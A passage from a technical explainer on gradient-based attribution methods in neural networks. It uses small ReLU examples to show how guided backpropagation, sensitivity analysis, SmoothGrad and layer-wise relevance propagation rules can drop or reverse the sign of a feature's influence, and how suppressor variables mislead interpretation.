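−y = 3·ReLU(2 − x) − ReLU(5 − x).

The signals at the hidden units are now +3 and −1. Clipping removes the −1, and GBP returns 3·(−1) = −3. So x receives −1 as an explanation of "yes" and −3 as an explanation of "no", and seems to count against both answers, although the gradients are +2 for "yes" and −2 for "no". In the mirror network, −3·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 4), the feature receives +1 for y and +3 for −y, and seems to support both.

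This follows from the loss of linearity that Sixt and colleagues describe. With one hidden layer, a unit that clipping removes from one explanation stays in the other, so subtracting the two recovers the gradient:

gradient = GBP(y) − GBP(−y).

For the example network, the formula gives −1 − (−3) = +2. It also gives a positive score to both inputs of y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂) in the unsaturated region. Each input has a GBP score of 0 for y and −1 for −y there, so the difference is 0 − (−1) = +1.

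In deeper networks the formula fails, because a signal can change sign on the way down. Take

y = ReLU(3 − ReLU(x))

at x = 1, where the inner unit has the value 1, the outer unit has the value 2 and the gradient is −1. For y, the outer unit receives +1 and passes it on. The weight of −1 between the two units turns it into −1, and the inner unit clips it. For −y, the outer unit receives −1 and clips it at once. Both explanations give x zero, so their difference is zero too, although the score depends on x. Running guided backpropagation twice is therefore no general remedy. Where it does work, it yields only the gradient, which a single ordinary backward pass would have given.

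### The same function in different networks

The GBP score of a feature depends on how a network computes its output as well as on what the output is. The following two networks give the same output whenever x₁ and x₂ are not negative, as with ordinary pixel values:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)).

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both networks output 2 and have gradients of +1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. In ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the backward signal at the only hidden unit is +1, so GBP matches the gradient and gives x₂ a score of −1. In the other network, x₂ passes through its own ReLU, where the backward signal is −1. GBP clips that signal, so x₂ gets a score of zero, even though the extra ReLU doesn't change the output when x₂ is positive.

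If x₂ could be negative, the two outputs would differ, but a slightly larger network has the same output as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) for all inputs. We can build it by replacing each input x with ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, GBP again gives x₂ a score of −1 in the small network and 0 in the larger one.

Rewiring can also reverse a sign. By the same identity, ReLU(2 − x) equals 2 − x + ReLU(x − 2), so the example network is the same function as

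y = 3x − 6 − 3·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(5 − x).

This version has a direct connection from x to the score with a weight of +3. At x = 1 the unit ReLU(x − 2) is off, so no active unit has a negative signal. GBP adds +3 from the direct connection to −1 from ReLU(5 − x) and returns +2, the correct value. The two networks have the same score for every x, but a user of guided backpropagation would conclude from this one that x counts in favour of the prediction and from the other that it counts against it.

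*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced a requirement called implementation invariance, which rules this out. As Sarpong and Commey define it, functionally equivalent models must receive identical attributions. The gradient satisfies this requirement because it depends only on how the output varies with the input. The chain rule gives the same answer whichever intermediate steps a network uses.

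The practical argument for the requirement is that a network usually has more parameters than it needs, so two training runs could end with different weights that compute the same function. If the attributions for the two networks differ, that does not reflect any difference in their behaviour.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation also violate this requirement, and their users accept this in return for other properties. Sarpong and Commey treat the choice between methods as a choice of which requirements to keep. The score of zero for x₂ is wrong about the larger network taken by itself, since changing x₂ changes that network's output. It would therefore be wrong even if an explanation of a network's inner workings ought to change when those workings do, as one could argue.

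Another small network from Shrikumar and colleagues makes the dependence on wiring more visible. It computes the smaller of two inputs as

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂),

with i₁ connected directly to the output. They note that the gradient, guided backpropagation and several other methods assign all the importance to one of the two inputs. In the case of GBP, the input it selects can be the wrong one. At i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 1 the output is 1, and only i₂ affects it. The gradient is accordingly 0 for i₁ and 1 for i₂. But the signal at the hidden unit is −1, so clipping removes it, and only the direct connection remains. GBP gives i₁ a score of 1 and i₂ a score of 0. Writing the same function as i₂ − ReLU(i₂ − i₁) gives the correct scores at this input, because the hidden unit is then off.

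### Clipping acts on sums

People often picture guided backpropagation as keeping only paths on which every unit is active and every connection is positive. Joshi and Guerzhoy explain the method in roughly these terms, saying that a pixel will be prominent only if at least one such path connects it to the output, and that the highlighted pixels "only activate features throughout the layers of the network".

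A pixel can receive a positive score only if a path of positive weights through active units connects it to the output. The pixel needs a positive weight to some first-layer unit whose signal is positive after clipping. That signal can be positive only if the unit has a positive weight to an active unit above it whose own signal is positive, and so on up to the output. But the score is not the total over such paths, and a highlighted pixel may also deactivate features.

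One exception in the table of four cases is a path with a negative first weight and positive weights above it. This path contributes a negative amount because guided backpropagation does not clip the signal after the first layer's weights. For example, if a pixel activates one feature with a weight of 3 and suppresses another with a weight of −1, and both features have a signal of 1, the pixel receives 3 − 1 = 2.

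The other exception arises because a unit adds up all the signals from the layer above before it clips. Consider two networks with an extra hidden layer, where a = ReLU(x) and x = 1:

- In y = ReLU(3a) + ReLU(4 − a), the unit a receives +3 from one unit above and −1 from the other. The sum is +2, which passes, so GBP gives x a score of 2. The only all-positive path would give 3. The path with a negative weight has survived and lowered the score.
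- In y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(4 − 3a), the unit a receives +1 and −3. The sum is −2, so clipping sets it to zero and GBP gives x zero. The gradient is −2. An all-positive path with a product of 1 exists, but it has disappeared along with the other.

For a given input and output score, clipping the signal at a unit removes every path through that unit. A feature's GBP score is exactly the sum, over the remaining active paths, of the product of the weights along each path. The weights keep their signs, so a path's product can be negative.

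A supporting feature's score therefore depends on which ReLUs do the clipping. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried two variants, one that clips at every ReLU and one that clips only at those in the convolutional layers. Suppose that in y = −ReLU(3 − ReLU(x)) the inner ReLU belongs to a convolutional layer and the outer one to a later, fully connected layer. At x = 1 the gradient is +1. If every ReLU clips, the outer one stops the signal of −1, and x receives zero. The convolutional-only variant lets the −1 through, the next weight of −1 turns it into +1, and x receives the correct score.

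The restricted variant still fails if the signal is negative when it reaches the convolutional layers. For example, the same network without the minus sign in front has a gradient of −1 but a GBP score of zero under both variants.

### Networks where clipping has no effect

Guided backpropagation gives the same result as the gradient if no active unit receives a negative signal. This holds for every input in an input-convex network, which Zimmermann and Loho (2026) define in *Hidden Monotonicity* as one whose weights are all non-negative, except possibly those of the first layer, and whose activation functions are convex and never decrease, as with ReLU. The backward pass starts with a signal of 1 and only multiplies by non-negative weights and adds until it has passed the first hidden layer, so there are no negative signals to clip. The first-layer weights can be negative, but the backward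 pass reaches them only after the last clipping step. If they are non-negative too, the network is monotone and all the scores are zero or positive.

The guarantee covers only differences from the gradient. A feature can still receive zero because the relevant units are off, and the gradient still doesn't measure a feature's contribution. The guarantee also holds only for the score y, not for −y. When explaining −y, the backward pass starts with −1, so every signal that reaches a hidden unit is zero or negative, and GBP returns zero for every feature unless the network has connections that bypass the hidden units.

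Few practical networks belong to this family. An input-convex network can only compute convex functions, whose slope never falls as an input increases. The slope of the example network falls from +2 to −1 at x = 2, so any ReLU network for that function must have a negative weight somewhere above the first layer. Whether that weight causes an error at a particular input depends on which units are active, as the version with the direct connection shows.

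Zimmermann and Loho also split an ordinary trained network into two parts with non-negative weights, f = g − h. Each part can only add evidence, and subtracting h replaces the inhibitory connections. They use this split in their own attribution methods. It shows that negative influence can be moved out of the backward pass without being discarded, provided that both parts are kept.

### Positive and negative path totals

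*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) uses a related split to describe the gradient itself. Every active path from a feature to the score has a product of weights, and the sign of the product depends on how many of the weights are negative. An even number gives a positive product and an odd number a negative one. Let P be the total size of the positive products and N the total size of the negative ones. Both totals are non-negative, and

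gradient = P − N.

The paper derives the two totals from a two-player game that moves backward through the network, from the score to the input. At each unit, the player whose turn it is can stop or continue, and the best strategy is to continue exactly when the unit is active. The next unit is chosen at random, with a probability proportional to the size of the connecting weight. The turn passes to the opponent if that weight is negative and otherwise stays with the same player. Each probability is the size of a weight divided by the total size of the weights at that unit, so the game multiplies each route by this total at every unit it passes to undo the division.

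In the example network, the game begins at y with the positive player. The weights into y are −3 and +1, and their absolute values sum to 4. With probability 3/4, the game moves to ReLU(2 − x), and the turn passes to the negative player because the weight is negative. With probability 1/4, it moves to ReLU(5 − x), and the positive player keeps the turn. Both units are active and have a weight of −1 from x, so the turn changes on the last step. The game therefore ends at x with the positive player 3/4 of the time and the negative player 1/4 of the time. Multiplying by 4 gives P = 3 and N = 1, so the gradient is 3 − 1 = +2.

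The theorems in *Playing the Network Backward* cover the gradient and a family of rules for layer-wise relevance propagation, but not guided backpropagation. Its two totals nevertheless make it easy to see what clipping removes. With one hidden layer, there are four kinds of path:

| First weight | Second weight | Belongs to | Kept by GBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | P | yes |
| − | − | P | no |
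| − | + | N | yes |
| + | − | N | no |

GBP keeps some of the positive total, P, and some of the negative total, N, so it does not consistently report everything that supports the score. In the example network, all of P runs through two negative weights and all of N runs through one negative and one positive weight, so GBP discards all of P and keeps all of N. In the mirror network, P is 1 and N is 3, and GBP keeps only P.

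Clipping changes the sign more easily when P and N are large relative to their difference. If P is 3 and N is 1, clipping has to remove a large part of P before the result turns negative. If P is 1,003 and N is 1,001, the gradient is again +2, but the result turns negative if clipping removes slightly more from P than from N. Zimmermann and Loho report that the gradients of their two non-negative parts become so large in deep networks that they had to subtract offsets to keep the computation stable. P and N probably grow in a similar way, since they also add up products of absolute weights. A small gradient in a deep network may then be the difference between two much larger totals, and clipping removes different amounts from each.

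## Sensitivity analysis and what it does with negative gradients

Sensitivity analysis keeps the negative signals that guided backpropagation removes. It runs an ordinary backward pass from the score to the input, then squares each feature's gradient or takes its absolute value. The largest results mark the features where a small change would affect the score most, as Simonyan and colleagues explain for pixels in an image.

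In the example network, y = −3·ReLU(2 − x) + ReLU(5 − x), the gradient at x = 1 is +2, so sensitivity analysis gives x a score of 4 if it squares the gradient and 2 if it takes the absolute value. In the mirror network, −3·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 4), the gradient is −2 and the squared score is again 4. A reader can tell from these scores that both outputs depend on x, but not that increasing x raises the first output and lowers the second.

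### Squaring removes the direction but keeps the feature

Sensitivity analysis gives a positive score to a feature that lowers the network's output. In f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the gradients are +1 and −1. Sensitivity analysis gives both features a score of 1, while guided backpropagation gives x₂ a score of zero. Sensitivity analysis squares the gradient only after computing it in full, so a feature scores zero only if its gradient is zero.

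Squaring the output of guided backpropagation would not bring back what clipping removed. For features A and B in the example with four hidden units, the squared scores are 1 and 25 for the gradient, but 1 and 4 for guided backpropagation. Unlike taking absolute values, squaring also exaggerates differences in size. B's gradient is five times the size of A's, but its squared score is 25 times as large, so weaker features can fade from a heatmap.

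When a yes-or-no classifier outputs a single score, squaring the gradients also makes the maps for "infected" and "not infected" identical, because the two sets differ only in sign.

Some tasks need only the magnitudes of the gradients. Simonyan and colleagues used absolute gradients to locate objects in photographs, expecting the most sensitive pixels to lie on the object. Their network had learned from image labels alone, not object locations. It had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 localisation challenge that allowed five guesses per image, compared with 29.9% for the winner.

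Leaving out the squaring is enough to recover the direction. But *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that the usefulness of the sign depends on the images. The handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset are always white, so a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class. For the photographs in ImageNet, absolute values gave clearer pictures. The paper suggests this is because the sign depends on context. A dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, though both are equally good evidence for "ball". The sign is easier to interpret for a feature with a fixed meaning, such as "immune".

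### Flat regions and sudden changes

Sensitivity analysis is local, like the gradient. In the example network, the squared gradient is 4 below x = 2, 1 between 2 and 5, and 0 above 5. The score of 0 is correct for small changes in x but doesn't reflect the effect of larger ones, as in the saturated region of Shrikumar and colleagues' network.

The gradient fails both Sensitivity(a) and completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the score and its value at a reference input. But according to Sarpong and Commey, it satisfies Sensitivity(b), which requires an attribution of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on.

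The gradient can also change abruptly between almost identical inputs. At x = 1.99, the example network's output is 2.98 and its gradient is +2. At x = 2.01, the output is 2.99 and the gradient is −1. Each gradient is correct at its own point, but someone who saw only one would get the wrong idea about the other.

Smilkov and colleagues observed similar changes in the image classifier Inception V3. They moved an image gradually toward a copy with a little random noise added. The two images looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. But the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed substantially, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

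### Noisy maps

Gradient maps of photographs often have high values scattered across the background. Smilkov and colleagues thought that fluctuations in the gradient might be the reason, but they also considered that the scattered pixels might matter to the network. Kim and colleagues tested the second explanation on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They replaced a 10×10 corner of every training image with random pixels and trained a network on the result. Its accuracy hardly changed, but the gradient was nonzero on the random patch. They concluded that gradient maps can be misleading.

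This conclusion holds if the map is meant to describe the task, since random pixels contain no information about the class, but not if it is meant to describe the network. A nonzero gradient on the patch means that changing the patch slightly would change the score, and a network can respond to irrelevant pixels if training has not fully removed its sensitivity to them.

Kim and colleagues also blocked hidden activations for 100 images. Blocking the object's activations affected the decision more than blocking the background's. This suggests that the background matters less to the network, but not that it has no effect.

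Training partly determines how noisy the maps are. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes a growing body of work that tries to improve explanations by changing how the model learns. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images made the gradient maps sharper. This can help someone still building a model, but it doesn't improve the explanation of an existing one, because retraining produces a different network.

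### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the resulting gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + εᵢ).

Here M is the gradient, n is the number of noisy copies, and each εᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They got the best maps with σ at 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, they found these maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed, especially on images with a uniform background. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct answer to compare them with.

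Sarpong and Commey point out that the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose score at x is the average of the original scores around x. A finite number of copies gives an estimate of it. For the example network with σ = 1, the exact averages are:

| x | Gradient | Average gradient | Average absolute gradient | Average GBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1.52 | 1.84 | −1.00 |
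| 1.9 | +2 | +0.62 | 1.54 | −1.00 |
| 2.1 | −1 | +0.38 | 1.46 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.16 | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Averaging removes the jump at x = 2, but it also changes the gradient's sign at x = 2.1. A small increase in x from there lowers the original network's output but raises the smoothed model's. At x = 6, some noisy copies fall below 5, where the function is no longer flat, so the average is nonzero. At x = 10 almost none do, so SmoothGrad reduces the problem of flat regions only near their edges.

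Sarpong and Commey note that taking absolute values before averaging breaks the equivalence with a smoothed model. Near x = 2, positive and negative gradients then add up instead of partly cancelling. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes two other variants: SquareGrad, which uses the squared gradient, and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradient across copies. In a linear model, this variance is zero for every feature, no matter how heavily the model relies on that feature.

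Smilkov and colleagues applied the same averaging to guided backpropagation and found that its maps also became more coherent. But clipping removes the path from every copy, so averaging cannot restore it. At x = 1, guided backpropagation's averaged score is still −1.00, although x supports the output.

### Suppressor variables

A gradient can be stable and have the correct sign, and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the data. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example with two measurement channels:

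x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

Here s is the brain signal of interest and d is a disturbance, such as the heartbeat. The best linear model uses weights of 1 and −1 to subtract the second channel from the first, which leaves exactly s.

If s = 1 and d = 3, the channels read 4 and 3, and the model outputs 1. If the second channel failed and read 0, the output would be 4. The model therefore depends on x₂, and the gradient of −1 is correct, because a higher x₂ lowers the output if x₁ stays the same. But if the disturbance is independent of the signal, x₂ alone carries no information about s. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature.

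Sensitivity analysis gives both channels a score of 1. Keeping the gradient's sign shows that they act in opposite directions, but a reader might then wrongly conclude that activity in the second channel is evidence against the signal.

A suppressor's weight can also be positive. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, so adding the channels cancels some of it. The best weighting gives the channel with no information about the class twice the weight of the informative one. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, the other has 0.04, and the weighted combination has 0.92.

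Haufe and colleagues add that a weight can have the opposite sign to the feature's association with the target. If x₁ = s + d and x₂ = 0.5s + d, then 2x₁ − 2x₂ = s, so the model gives x₂ a weight of −2, although x₂ tends to be higher when s is higher.

Guided backpropagation does not solve this problem. In a linear model it returns the weights, just as the gradient does (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*). If each channel had a positive value and first passed through its own ReLU, guided backpropagation would give x₂ zero in the first example and 2 in the second. The zero would happen to match the missing association, but it would hide that the model fails without x₂.

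For linear models, Haufe and colleagues calculate an activation pattern, which for a model with one output amounts to the covariance between each channel and that output. It is zero for x₂ in the first example and positive for x₂ in the example with a weight of −2. They tested the method on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 measurements from 64 channels. The weights of three classifiers had correlations between 0.44 and 0.76 with the true pattern, while the activation patterns had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. However, a channel with a pattern value of zero can still be essential to the model, so activation patterns cannot replace gradients for finding out what the model uses.

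### Tests with known answers

Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark for the suppressor problem. They proposed that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8×8 pixels, and trained linear classifiers on them. The signal was in the upper and lower left corners of the image. A disturbance covered both upper corners, so it overlapped with the signal only on the left.

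The gradient and most of the other methods assigned substantial importance to the upper right corner. Scores for distinguishing important from unimportant pixels ranged from about 0.6 for some methods to nearly 1 for methods based on activation patterns, with 0.5 being chance. On individual images, the gradient came just behind two pattern-based methods. Wilming and colleagues took absolute values before scoring, so the benchmark did not test whether the signs were correct.

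Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the result for the gradient exactly. Their first feature contains the class signal plus noise, and the second contains only noise. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best weights are

w₁ = α and w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂,

where α is a positive number that scales the weights to length 1. The suppressor's gradient thus has the opposite sign to the noise correlation. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5, which the paper uses in an illustration, and c = 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71. With c = −0.8, the second weight becomes +0.71, although the feature is equally uninformative about the class in both cases.

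The same paper shows that tests based on removing or shuffling features also rate the suppressor as important, because the model's predictions get worse without it. This is the right result for measuring reliance, but a highlighted feature can pass such a test without having any association with the target.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the benchmark to nonlinear problems. Networks had to distinguish T-shaped from L-shaped blocks on different backgrounds, with 40,000 images per dataset. Smoothing the random background made neighbouring pixels correlated, so pixels outside a shape could help a network remove noise from pixels inside it. The 16 explanation methods usually performed worse on these backgrounds than on unsmoothed noise. In two of the four problems, a simple edge detector that ignored the network outperformed nearly all of them. The study again used absolute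 values.

Removing the correlations before training sometimes helps. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested five ways of doing this with the same 16 explanation methods. Averaged over all methods and problems, three nearly restored performance to its level with uncorrelated backgrounds, but the improvement varied widely between explanation methods and networks. This approach also requires training a new model on the transformed data.

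*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of cats and dogs to test whether attributions reflect what a network has learned. For some networks, a watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the training images, so it was a useful clue. For others, it appeared on half of the images in each class, or on none. The networks trained with the clue relied on it, since their score for telling cats from dogs fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

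The five attribution methods in the study nevertheless highlighted the watermark for all three groups of networks. When the watermark was present, pixels in its area received about twice the average importance. Its presence explained 45–67% of the variation in this relative importance. Whether the watermark had been a clue in training or had appeared equally often on both animals explained only 2–3%. Clark and colleagues concluded that visually prominent structures drive the attributions.

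The five methods included the deconvolutional network but not the plain gradient or guided backpropagation. The experimenters also took absolute values, which may have hidden a difference between the networks. A network that has learned to associate the watermark with dogs should respond to it in a consistent direction, while the other networks might respond in either direction.

### Reading a negative gradient

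One could object that a suppressor does contain information about the target, just not on its own. In the first example from Haufe and colleagues, when x₁ = 4, s is 1 if x₂ = 3 and 2 if x₂ = 2. Among measurements with the same x₁, a higher x₂ means a lower s, so the negative weight matches a real association. *cc-Shapley* (2026) relates suppression to collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become associated once their common effect is known. Here s and d are both causes of x₁. Requiring an important feature to be informative by itself is therefore a choice, and it leaves out information that exists only in combinations of features.

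But the gradient alone cannot establish even this conditional association. It depends only on the model, and a badly trained model could have the same weight of −1 on data where no such association exists. The sign supports only the claim that a small increase in x₂ would lower this model's output if the other features stayed the same.

Any claim about the target also requires data. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) fits a linear model around one input, then uses nearby data to convert that model's weights into a local activation pattern.

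Confusing the model with the target can lead to bad decisions. Wilming and colleagues' 2021 paper describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct the marker, and a clinician who sees this might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) similarly warns that explanations suggesting what to change to get a different prediction may include suppressors, and changing a suppressor has no effect on the real target. In the brain example, adding 1 to the second channel's reading would lower the model's output by 1 but leave the brain signal unchanged.

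## Layer-wise relevance propagation and signed contributions

Unlike sensitivity analysis, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is meant to split a classifier's score into a sum with one term per input feature, called that feature's relevance. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They intended positive relevance as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. But LRP is a family of rules, and some popular ones produce the same errors as guided backpropagation.

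### How LRP divides the score

LRP sets the relevance of the output being explained to that output's score, and the relevance of all other outputs to zero. It then works backward one layer at a time, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it. If a unit feeds into several others, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them.

Suppose unit i has activation aᵢ and connects to unit j in the layer above with weight wᵢⱼ. Its contribution to unit j is zᵢⱼ = aᵢ·wᵢⱼ. Unit j adds up all such contributions and its bias bⱼ, which gives zⱼ, and then applies ReLU. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, the basic rule gives unit i the share

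Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ)·Rⱼ.

In LRP, a share has the opposite sign to Rⱼ when the contribution zᵢⱼ has the opposite sign to the total zⱼ. Such a share indicates that the lower unit reduces the magnitude of zⱼ.

The bias counts as one more input, with contribution bⱼ, and receives the share (bⱼ/zⱼ)·Rⱼ. When the relevance assigned to biases is included, the total relevance in every layer equals the score. Bach and colleagues call this conservation.

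Conservation does not ensure correct signs. Take the linear model y = 3x₁ − 2x₂ with both features equal to 1, so that the score is 1. Dividing the score in proportion to the absolute contributions assigns 0.6 to x₁ and 0.4 to x₂. These add up to 1, but x₂ seems to support the score. The basic rule assigns 3 and −2, which also add up to 1 but keep the negative sign of x₂'s contribution. Bach and colleagues use a similar example to show that a division can satisfy conservation without being a sensible explanation.

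### The ε, αβ and z+ rules

The basic rule is unstable when positive and negative contributions almost cancel, because zⱼ is then close to zero and the shares become very large. The ε rule moves the denominator away from zero by a positive number ε:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))·Rⱼ.

Here sign(zⱼ) is −1 if zⱼ is negative and +1 otherwise. The rule loses some relevance at each step, so conservation holds only approximately.

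The αβ rule avoids small denominators by treating the two signs separately. Let zᵢⱼ⁺ be the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and let zᵢⱼ⁻ be the size of the contribution if it is negative and zero otherwise. Let zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ be the totals of each kind at unit j, including the bias. Then

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α·zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β·zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻)·Rⱼ, with α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0.

The numbers α and β set the weights of positive and negative contributions, respectively. A common choice is α = 2 and β = 1. Bach and colleagues wrote β as a negative number, so their α = 2, β = −1 is the same setting.

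The z+ rule is the case α = 1, β = 0:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺)·Rⱼ.

One rule for layer-wise relevance propagation ignores negative contributions. *Playing the Network Backward* notes that Deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backprop also use this rule.

Papers do not always specify which rule "LRP" refers to. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, use the name for the z+ rule only. Baldassarre and Azizpour say they used the ε rule, but the formula in their appendix contains only positive contributions, which makes it the z+ rule with a stabiliser. That formula can't produce both positive and negative relevance for the same prediction, yet their results contain both, so their code probably used a different formula.

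### The three rules on the example network

In the network y = −3·ReLU(2 − x) + ReLU(5 − x) at x = 1, the hidden units have values 1 and 4 and contribute −3 and +4 to the score of 1. The input x contributes −1 to each unit's value, and the biases contribute 2 to the first and 5 to the second.

With the ε rule and ε near 0, the first unit receives (−3/1)·1 = −3 and the second receives (4/1)·1 = +4. The first unit passes (−1/1)·(−3) = +3 to x and (2/1)·(−3) = −6 to its bias. The second passes (−1/4)·4 = −1 to x and (5/4)·4 = +5 to its bias. In total, x receives +2 and the biases receive −1.

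The z+ rule gives all the relevance, +1, to the second unit because that unit makes the only positive contribution to the score. Within that unit, the contribution of x is negative, so the bias receives all the relevance and x receives zero.

Under the αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1, the second unit receives 2·(4/4)·1 = +2 and the first receives −1·(3/3)·1 = −1. In both units, x makes the only negative contribution and the bias makes the only positive one. The first unit therefore passes −1·(−1) = +1 to x and 2·(−1) = −2 to its bias. The second passes −1·2 = −2 to x and 2·2 = +4 to its bias. In total, x receives −1 and the biases receive +2.

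| | First unit | Second unit | x via first unit | x via second unit | Total for x | Biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε rule, ε near 0 | −3 | +4 | +3 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| z+ rule | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| αβ rule, α = 2, β = 1 | −1 | +2 | +1 | −2 | −1 | +2 |

All three rules conserve the score, but only the ε rule gives x the correct sign. The z+ rule gives x a score of zero, and the αβ rule gives it the wrong sign. So whether LRP avoids the failure of guided backpropagation depends on the rule.

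The αβ rule also gives x −1, but for a different reason than guided backpropagation. It keeps the supporting path through the first unit but assigns it too little relevance. Because the rule divides each contribution by the total for its own sign, the first unit's relevance is −1 times the score however strong its inhibitory connection is. If the weight of −3 becomes −a, the score is 4 − a. The ε rule then gives x a relevance of a − 1, while the αβ rule gives it minus the score, so the two have opposite signs for every a between 1 and 4. Changing α and β doesn't help, since x receives −β times the score for any permitted values.

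The z+ rule can also reverse the sign of a contribution. In the mirror network, −3·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 4) at x = 1, the score is 2 and x lowers it. The ε rule assigns x a relevance of −2. The z+ rule sends all the relevance to the second unit, where x contributes 1 and the bias contributes 4, so x receives 2·(1/5) = +0.4.

In the mirror network, the αβ rule gives x −2.4, which has the correct sign, but the total relevance is now 4 instead of 2. Neither hidden unit contributes negatively to the output, so no unit can receive the negative share of the output's relevance, and only the doubled positive share remains. Zeros in the inputs or weights make such cases more likely. Baldassarre and Azizpour avoided the αβ rule with β ≠ 0 because they found it quite unstable in their graph networks, where zeros were common.

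Zheng and colleagues call guided backpropagation and the z+ rule "negative filtering rules" because both delete negative terms from the backward pass. Guided backpropagation deletes negative signals but keeps the signs of the first-layer weights, while the z+ rule deletes every negative contribution, including those in the first layer. If the inputs are not negative, the z+ rule therefore keeps exactly the paths on which every weight is positive. People often mistakenly think guided backpropagation does this. The z+ rule can never give a feature the opposite sign to the score. A further problem is that stacking many z+ layers makes the heatmap depend very little on the last layers of the network.

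### Large stabilisers, biases and mixed rules

Even the ε rule can reverse a sign if ε is large. Applied to both layers of the example network, it gives x

(8 − ε) / ((1 + ε)²·(4 + ε)).

This is +2 at ε = 0, +0.35 at ε = 1 and negative for any ε above 8. A large ε reduces relevance more at units with small values. Here the path that supports the score runs through the unit with a value of 1, and the opposing path runs through the unit with a value of 4. The negative number is tiny, but heatmaps usually rescale relevance before display, so a reader would not see how small it is.

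Bach and colleagues tried ε = 0.01 and ε = 100 on an image classifier, and saw less negative relevance and less fine detail with the larger value. They suggested that much of the negative relevance comes from units whose positive and negative inputs almost cancel, and that a large ε suppresses the relevance passed through these units. They presented this as a qualitative argument based on only a small number of images.

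The relevance scores also depend on how biases are treated. Bach and colleagues mention that the biases' relevance could be redistributed to the units below. In the example network, x would then receive the whole score, +1. In the mirror network, x would also receive the whole score, +2, even though it lowers that score. When a network has only one input and the biases keep no relevance, full conservation makes the input's relevance equal the score, whether the input raises or lowers it.

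Practitioners often use different rules in different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes a tissue classifier with the ε rule (ε = 1) applied in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. The paper treats negative values, shown in blue, as contradicting the class. On the example network, using the ε rule (ε near 0) for the output and the αβ rule (α = 2, β = 1) for the hidden units would give x a score of 3 − 4 = −1. A reader would wrongly conclude that x counts against the prediction.

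### Why the basic rule equals gradient times input

In a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, the basic rule gives each feature its gradient multiplied by its value. To see why, let sⱼ be the ordinary backward signal at the output of unit j, without clipping. At the network's output, the signal is 1 and the relevance is the score, so relevance equals value times signal. Suppose that this also holds for unit j, so that Rⱼ = aⱼ·sⱼ. If the unit is active, aⱼ equals zⱼ, and the division cancels:

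Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢ·wᵢⱼ / zⱼ)·zⱼ·sⱼ = aᵢ·wᵢⱼ·sⱼ.

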